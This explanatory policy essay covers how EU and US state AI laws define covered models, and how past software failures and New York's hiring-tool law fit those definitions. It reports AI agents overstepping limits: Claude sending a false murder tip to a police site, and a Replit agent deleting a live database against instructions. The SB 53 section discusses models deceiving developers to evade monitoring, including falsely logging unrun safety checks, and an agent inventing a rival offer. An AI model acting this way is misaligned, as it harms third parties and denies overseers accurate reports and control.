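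These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

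California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of any risks it finds in its internal use of its models. The act's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer could hide an incident without risking a fine under the act.

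New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. It banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Repeat violations could cost $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced most of the text with California's. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the ban on risky releases and sets much lower fines. But it gives developers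 only 72 hours to report an incident, and requires large ones to file a statement with the state naming their owners and contacts.

Illinois followed in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise combines California's thresholds with New York's deadline and fines. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three states' laws as a national standard in practice, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

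| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Highest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^23 for basic duties; over 10^25 for systemic risk | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | $500 million | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
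| Illinois | Over 10^26 | $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; risk plans and audits from January 2028 |

### Evasion and deception in SB 53

The trigger in SB 53 is a number and the duty-holder is a company, but California's legislature described the danger very differently. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

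- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

A model could give the help in the first item without having any goals, much as a chemistry textbook could. But the third item of the definition relies on the intentional stance, because to evade control is to act in ways that make sense for something trying to avoid it. A lorry with failed brakes is out of control, but nobody would say it was evading its driver.

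The comparison with human crimes also relies on the intentional stance. SB 53 specifically includes theft by false pretence, which a person commits only by knowingly deceiving the victim. Anyone applying this to software has to imagine a human doing the same thing and decide what that human would have known and meant. Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model cheated suppliers out of more than $1 billion in one incident by inventing a rival offer, as the bakery agent did. Whether this counted as theft would again depend on whether the agent had the true prices in its records. The first version of New York's law was more explicit, referring to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence".

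The intentional stance matters most in the rules on reporting. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or some other harm to have happened already. The fourth occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test that the developer designed to provoke it doesn't count. The fourth kind is the only one that a developer must report before any harm has happened, and the developer can recognise it only by interpreting what the model was trying to do.

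Developers will sometimes find it hard to tell whether a model was hiding something or made an error. Suppose a model logs a safety check that it never ran. Either explanation is possible, but its developer would rather call it an error. The developer could rerun the task with and without monitoring to see whether the false entries appear only when they help the model avoid a control. Wrongly calling the entry an error would do less harm than a mistake about the trigger, because the company would leave out one report but still have all its other duties under the act.

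SB 53 uses the intentional stance only to describe a danger, not to hold the model responsible. A large developer pays a fine for failing to report a model's deception, misleading the public about the risk, or ignoring its own safety plan, but not for the deception itself.

### What training compute misses

Training compute is popular with lawmakers for good reasons. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small developers, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one for now.

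*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that when bigger initial training runs were the main source of progress, regulators could follow the chips and electricity, and could roughly predict a model's abilities from what went into it. But developers can also improve models by using distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, by letting a model do more computation each time it answers, or by connecting it to tools after training.

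An invented example shows how far this can go. A developer has a large model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and training it took 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer then uses its output to train a smaller model with 80 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating the operations needed to train a model like this:

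C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (8 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24

The compute counted for the smaller model is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, because the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model. The developer then makes three improvements and tests the smaller model on a set of hacking tasks.

| Stage | Training compute | Hacking tasks completed |
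|---|---|---|
| Learns from the larger model | 9.6 × 10^24 | 15% |
| Practises coding by trial and error | 9.8 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Writes 100 times as much working before each answer | 9.8 × 10^24 | 40% |
| Gets a web browser and can run its own code | 9.8 × 10^24 | 60% |

The success rates are made up, but the compute column follows the EU's method. The model completes four times as many tasks after a 2% increase in training compute. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so an answer with 50,000 tokens of working uses about 8 × 10^15 operations. After 1.2 billion such answers, running the model would have used as much computation as training it, and none of the computation used to run it would count towards the threshold.

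The guidelines treat the larger model's output even more strangely. Suppose 1 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens came from the larger model, and generating them took about 10^24 operations. The guidelines count those operations only if the developer keeps the text private, in which case the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold. Publishing the text would put the model back under it. The Commission excludes public AI-written text because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text, but this developer knows where the text came from. The guidelines also let a provider's estimate be wrong by up to 30%, which is more than the difference between the two totals.

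The smaller model is far below the American threshold of 10^26. The first version of New York's law would probably still have covered it, because that version included distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The smaller model would cost about $11 million, given the chip speed in one of the Commission's examples and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The 2026 amendment removed the clause on distilled models.

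### Ways to adjust the threshold

The EU's AI Act offers a partial remedy. It treats a model that matches the most advanced ones as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act's criteria for designation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can use and whether it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU. Officials therefore consider something close to agency, but as one factor among several. But a provider whose model is below the compute threshold normally has no duty to notify the Commission, so officials would have to discover the model themselves or hear about it from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

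A fixed threshold also starts to cover too many models as training runs grow. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and national governments had asked the Commission to update it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

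California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Center for Data Innovation prefers a federal definition that changes over time and is based on the capabilities that worry lawmakers. Such a definition would deal with distillation better than a compute threshold does, but developers would find out later than under a compute threshold whether the law covered them.

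### Regulating the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as a whole, and the invented example shows one advantage of this. The company in the example is a frontier developer because of its larger model, but SB 53 requires its safety plan and public reports to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the duties depended on the company rather than on each model, they could extend to the smaller model too.

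SB 53 already protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to the public from any of the developer's foundation models, large or small. The act would therefore protect such an employee who reported a serious danger from the distilled model, even though the company doesn't have to publish anything about that model.

Company-wide rules also suit risks that arise before a model becomes a product. A developer might use a new model for its own research for months, and thieves could steal it during that time. A law that applied only when a customer used the model would not cover that theft. The EU's AI Act may already cover some of these cases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

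The main difficulty is that dangerous models may not stay with large companies. If a start-up with 30 employees trained the 80-billion-parameter model on text that someone else had published, a law about large developers would not cover it. California's legislature accepted this risk openly, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. Starting with large developers is reasonable if only the largest companies can build the most dangerous models today, but distillation shortens the time before others can.

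A legislature must also choose how to measure a company's size. Under the state laws, a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and earned $50 million from customers would not be "large", however capable its models were. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to measure spending on AI research or computing, which would include that laboratory. But a carmaker could also pass a spending threshold through its work on driver assistance, and it would make little sense to require a carmaker to plan for biological weapons. A law could avoid this by covering only companies with both high spending and a general-purpose model, although it would then depend partly on the model again. It is easier to address companies that split into smaller ones to stay under the threshold, since the state laws already add affiliates' revenue together.

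Another company-based proposal, published in Lawfare in 2026, would create an industry body whose rules legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to stifle it, and the proposed governance structure is meant to prevent both. Someone would still have to define "frontier developer" to decide who must join.

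## Harmful software failures and which definitions would have covered them

None of the best-documented software disasters of the past 25 years involved a large AI model, and most involved no AI. Judges, public inquiries and regulators have described several of them in enough detail to work out which current definitions the software would have met.

### The same averaging mistake in two countries

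Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used software to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't provide enough information, the government declared that they owed it money, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

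In a hypothetical case, a shop worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the worker would seem to have been overpaid A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights, despite owing nothing.

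The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The judge thought ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw, since many people on benefits have casual or irregular work.

Robodebt didn't learn from data but followed a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to the public inquiry, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The inquiry also found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and sending out debts during one phase of the scheme, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). Its proposed remedies therefore cover automation whether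 or not it uses AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a clear way for people to seek review, publication of the business rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them.

Michigan had made nearly the same mistake with MiDAS, the software that ran its unemployment insurance. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of these cases and found 93% of those to be wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter in 72% of the decisions it had reversed by then. Someone who earned $6,500 and then lost their job halfway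 through the quarter would appear to have earned $500 in every one of its 13 weeks, including those for which they claimed benefits.

The 93% figure applied to cases in which the computer made the determination, according to The Washington Times (2017). In the agency's later review of 28,000 cases, staff had checked about half by May 2017 and overturned 47.5% of those. A reversal didn't establish that the claimant was innocent, because the agency reversed cases based on quarterly averages unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. The error rate was terrible on either figure. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

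MiDAS also seems to have been rule-based. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors that MiDAS could send out a questionnaire and decide certain kinds of fraud case, but not those specific to pandemic benefits, because nobody had programmed it to. This doesn't rule out a trained component somewhere in the system. Fraud requires an intentional false statement, so MiDAS, which nobody would describe as having beliefs, was making official findings about the beliefs of tens of thousands of people.

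### Officials who trusted the computer

Robodebt and MiDAS did their damage largely without human review, but at the British Post Office people made the harmful decisions themselves, using false figures from the Horizon computer system. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should have. Bugs made it show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) recounts that some had to repay small sums they had never lost, while others went to prison.

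About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. More than 10,000 people are seeking redress, and the inquiry linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal (Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*). The inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, found that some senior people at the Post Office knew about Horizon's bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025).

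Horizon was accounting software that did not learn from data. English law made its errors unusually dangerous. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement while the Post Office was still installing Horizon, and courts then presumed that computers worked unless the defendant produced some evidence of a fault. A subpostmaster with no access to the system's error logs had little chance of doing so. Restoring the old rule would have helped more directly than any definition of AI, and it would cover a trained model's output too.

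It is harder to say whether a law on automated decisions would have covered Horizon. People decided to bring each prosecution, usually at the Post Office but sometimes at other bodies such as the Crown Prosecution Service. But they drew strongly on Horizon's figures, which might be enough for such a law to apply under the SCHUFA judgment. The figures may still not count because they described a branch's cash rather than a person, although the Post Office tied them to a person by holding the subpostmaster responsible for any shortfall.

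The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is the one case here in which officials relied on a model that had learned from data. The Dutch tax authority, which paid these benefits, used a model built from earlier applications to give new ones a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority reported that one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

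A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the count has since grown, but the model selected only some of them. Much of the damage came from a policy that could make a family repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing document. That policy would still have ruined families even if the model that helped officials choose whom to check had been fair.

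### Software that acts without approval

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of unintended trading. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the American market regulator, traces the failure to a technician who did not copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

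Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the switch turned Power Peg on again seven years later, the server kept sending child orders after the customers' orders were complete. From 212 parent orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The price of 37 of those stocks moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong price. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

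SMARS did not learn from data. It is hard to say whether it was a software agent. It was built to complete orders through many actions that no person approved, but a goal in Sartor's sense ends once the result occurs, and Power Peg had lost the code that stopped it once an order was filled. Anyone predicting SMARS's behavior from its apparent goal of filling orders, or from its intended design, would have expected it to stop. An engineer who had read the code on that server could have predicted the disaster.

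The rule that did apply to Knight does not depend on such questions. Since 2011, American brokers with direct access to the markets have had to maintain controls to prevent erroneous orders, whatever software produces them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

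The EU's rules on financial markets, which took effect in 2018, define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets the terms of an order, with little or no human involvement. Those terms include whether to place the order, and its timing, price or quantity. The definition covers both fixed formulas and neural networks. It excludes systems that only pass orders on to a trading venue, so a firm might try to avoid the rules by calling its software a router. The definition would probably still have covered SMARS, because SMARS also chose the timing and size of the child orders. Firms covered by the rules must test their systems, set trading limits and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

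This definition is easier to apply than one based on agency because it names an activity that an inspector can find in a firm's order records. But it does not apply outside financial markets. To regulate software this way, a legislature would have to identify each dangerous activity in advance, and an AI agent can do many things its owner never listed.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that the company's AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In July, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to one of these, a Philadelphia police site. The tip ended up in the site's records as spam and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October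 (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)), and the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)).

Anthropic found that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit came closer to causing serious loss when it deleted a user's live database after he had told it to make no changes. He later recovered the data. Neither the deletion nor the false tip was a decision about a person, though the tip might have led to one if detectives had acted on it.

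### Six failures and four triggers

The table applies laws that mostly did not exist when these failures happened. It shows only whether the software fits each definition, regardless of where the events took place or whether any exemptions applied. "Agent" means a program that pursues a goal without step-by-step approval. The other columns use Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk.

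| Failure | Agent | EU AI system | Automated decision | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unclear: it acted without approval, but in fixed steps | No: people wrote all its rules | Yes: it raised debts with no real human review | No: it had no trained model |
| MiDAS | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably not: the agency describes programmed rules | Yes, until August 2015: it made fraud findings alone | No: no model that large existed |
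| Horizon | No: it kept accounts | No: people wrote all its rules | Unclear: people chose whom to prosecute, but relied on its figures | No: it had no trained model |
| Dutch risk model | No: it only produced scores | Yes: it learned from earlier applications | Unclear: officials checked the files it selected | No: no model that large existed |
| Knight Capital | Unclear: it traded without approval, but nothing told it to stop | No: it followed fixed instructions | No: it decided nothing about a person | No: it had no trained model |
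| Claude's false tip | Yes: it acted on a website without approval | Yes: it runs on a trained model | No: it decided nothing about a person | Unclear: the training compute isn't public |

None of the four triggers clearly covers more than two of the six failures, and none clearly covers Horizon or Knight Capital. The agent column is the least settled, with three unclear cases even though courts or regulators have published detailed accounts of what the software did. More facts about Robodebt wouldn't resolve the doubt, which is about whether carrying out a fixed sequence counts as pursuing a goal. A department deciding in 2015 whether a law covering agents applied to its new system would have faced the same doubt.

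A trigger based on what software is permitted to do without approval does better here. It would cover Robodebt, which sent out debt notices; MiDAS, which imposed penalties; SMARS, which placed orders; and Claude, which submitted a form. It would miss the Dutch model, whose scores went to officials, and probably Horizon, which changed only the Post Office's own accounts. A law on automated decisions that was broader than the GDPR could cover some of what this trigger misses. Colorado's act covers scores that materially influence decisions about public benefits, which fits the Dutch model well. It's doubtful that the act would cover Horizon, because prosecutions aren't on its list of consequential decisions.

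A "yes" in the table also doesn't mean that the law would require much. The two systems that clearly meet the EU's definition of AI would be subject to very different requirements under the Act. The Dutch model would be high-risk and would need data checks and human oversight once those duties begin. Sending a tip through a public web form isn't on the high-risk list. If a company sold an agent that did this, the agent would count as an AI system under the Act, but that use would trigger very few requirements.

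### What famous failures leave out

Most of these six cases are well known because they harmed thousands of people, ended up in court or led a government to investigate itself, so they don't represent software failures in general. A private lender that wrongly refuses 3% of its applicants may never attract an inquiry, and the applicants may never learn about each other. Even very large mistakes can stay fairly obscure. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes another unlawful method of calculating Australian benefit debts, which affected almost three million people and A$4.31 billion of debts. It affected about seven times as many people as Robodebt but received far less attention abroad.

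The cases also reflect what software organisations were using at the time. Four of the six systems did not, or probably did not, learn from data, but most software in government offices in 2013 was of that kind, and nobody was using AI agents like today's. The table therefore can't show that rule-based software is more dangerous than AI, or that agents are fairly harmless. A fair comparison would require knowing how many systems of each kind were in use, including those that worked, and nobody has that count.

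Some failures are also easier to discover than others. A Robodebt victim could use a few payslips to show that their averaged income was wrong. A family whose risk score was too high because of a badly fitted weight would have no similar evidence, and officials might not notice the error either. If errors in trained models are harder to find, they will be underrepresented in published cases.

Coverage also doesn't prove that a rule would have prevented the harm. Knight Capital was already subject to the market access rule, and its chief executive had certified the firm's controls for 2012, though the SEC found that certificate defective. A router that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have exposed the problem almost immediately, but the rule didn't ensure that Knight had one.

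Under Robodebt, benefit claimants could already appeal to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected income averaging. The government kept using the method despite legal advice that it was unlawful, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A new right to contest automated decisions would have added little, because officials were already ignoring the tribunal's rulings. Publishing the business rules might have done more, since outside lawyers could then have challenged the method for everyone at once. The legal scholar Terry Carney, who ruled against income averaging as a tribunal member in 2017, writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

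Older law applied to most of these failures. Australian courts decided the Robodebt cases under a 1991 social security act and ordinary claims for compensation. Michigan's highest court allowed MiDAS claimants to seek damages under the state constitution, and the Dutch regulator used data protection law. The older law was often applied too late, and in the Horizon cases its presumption that computers work correctly made matters worse. But a legislature should know why the older law failed before adding a new definition.

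In Australia's Robodebt case, officials' intent mattered more than anything about the software. When the court approved the first settlement in 2021, for A$112 million, the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which concerned whether officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were reckless about it. In June 2026, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

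Older law covers the false tip in Philadelphia less well. Giving false information to the police is generally an offence only if a person knew the information was false, and it seems nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it. If Philadelphia's police sued, they would face the same obstacle as the mill suing over the flour-buying agent's false price. Unlike the mill, they lost no money, so they would also have little to claim under a rule of reasonable care or strict liability.

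## How firms and agencies have used the edges of the definitions

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish bias audits of some of their hiring software. Researchers who looked for these audits found very few, but this doesn't show that employers have found a way around the law. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an unchanged activity outside a rule. An employer with no published audit may have done that, but it may instead have knowingly broken the law, misread an unclear definition, or stopped using the software, and an outsider may be unable to tell which.

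### What New York's rules left out

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in outcomes between sexes and racial groups, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

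In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter takes seriously "substantially assists" the recruiter. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) chose a much narrower meaning. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
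- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, such as by a person.

An employer can avoid the second condition by adjusting a percentage, though that percentage may not reflect how much the software influences the result. Suppose an employer shortlists candidates on a combined mark, with 40% from the software and 60% from a recruiter's rating. The recruiter gives nearly everyone between 6 and 8 out of 10, while the software's scores span the whole scale. One candidate gets 9 from the software and 6 from the recruiter, which combine to 7.2. Another gets 4 and 8, which combine to 6.4. The first candidate ranks higher because of the software's score, even though the recruiter rated that candidate near the bottom. The law still wouldn't cover the tool if "weight" means the stated percentage.

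The rules also limit which techniques count. A computer must at least partly determine the inputs or how much weight each one gets. If recruiters wrote their own points table, the law doesn't apply, even if they designed it to discriminate. The rules seem to cover more than deep learning, although *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes them as restricting the law to it. A computer also sets the weights in a logistic regression, so the rules would probably cover a hiring version of the benefits screener.

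Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits and read 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often wanted the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city kept it. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Lobbying in a public consultation can achieve the same result as arbitrage, but earlier and without any firm having to change its product.

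### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what employers did next. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, but without submitting applications. They covered a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

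Researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. Only 26 employers replied to the researchers' emails, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The other 373 employers may still have complied. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document and call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the firm can tell whether it complied. The right-hand column below applies the city's rules to each explanation.

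| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no hiring tool of this kind | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and kept the results private | Yes, if the tool is covered |
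| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Probably, since the rules require a conspicuous place |

The third explanation causes the most trouble, because an employer's duties then depend on how much weight it gives the score. Two employers can use the same product and have different duties, and a job seeker can't see the difference. The 23 replies suggest that either this explanation or the first is common, but they don't show which, and employers with something to hide had little reason to reply.

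Later searches found more audits but couldn't solve this problem. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, in 44 reports published up to November 2024, which took hundreds of hours to collect. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because tracking software may only store applications, and even software that ranks people is exempt if the employer gives the ranking too little weight.

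### Signs of avoidance, and of plain non-compliance

The best evidence of deliberate behaviour comes from audit providers. Several told Groves and colleagues that employers had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, as Wright and colleagues report. (The two studies were companion projects that shared some researchers, so they aren't fully independent.) If the providers were right that the tools were covered, these employers broke the law rather than using an edge of the definition.

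Employers had a motive not to publish their audits, because the results could suggest discrimination. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet people in the audit business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. One employer removed an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8, possibly because it had stopped using the tool, and didn't reply when the researchers asked why.

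Fines for one violation a day come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A lawyer might therefore reasonably tell a client that publishing a bad audit is riskier than publishing nothing, and a clearer definition wouldn't change that advice.

Some employers seem to have misunderstood the rules. The students found notices in which companies said they didn't rely solely on automated tools. That isn't enough for an exemption, because the rules also cover a tool that outweighs every other criterion. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who studies hiring software, said in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) that firms could escape by claiming some human involvement. She may be right about what firms were getting away with, but she overstates what the rules allow.

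Other employers stopped using the software, at least in New York. An employment lawyer told Columbia News Service that some of his clients had done so, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. The software can't discriminate against applicants it doesn't assess, but whether they are better off depends on the recruiters who now assess them. The law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters' decisions.

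Large employers may find it hard to go back to reading every application. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one financial year, or about 29 for each post. It gave these figures in a public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, where it asked the city to consider exempting health care.

### What the state's auditors could and couldn't see

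In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had relied mainly on complaints. State auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The absence of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers complied.

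The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. The comparison reflects badly on the department. But all 32 companies were on the list because they had published audits, so the 17 problems show that firms which accepted the law often applied it badly, not how many others wrongly decided they were exempt.

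DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't reassuring given how little it had looked. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no proactive investigative powers, whereas the Comptroller found that it could act proactively but rarely did.

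The department may be changing course. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new data team and a more aggressive commissioner, who has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. To add to the earlier studies' findings, investigators would need to ask employers that posted nothing how they reach their decisions.

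### Public agencies that weren't sure

Firms facing fines have a reason to find a definition confusing, so confusion among public agencies with little to gain is better evidence that the definition is unclear. In 2025 the Comptroller examined how four New York State agencies used AI and found uncertainty over whether existing tools qualified as AI, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The Office for the Aging wasn't sure whether the state's AI policy covered an AI companion device it provided to older people.

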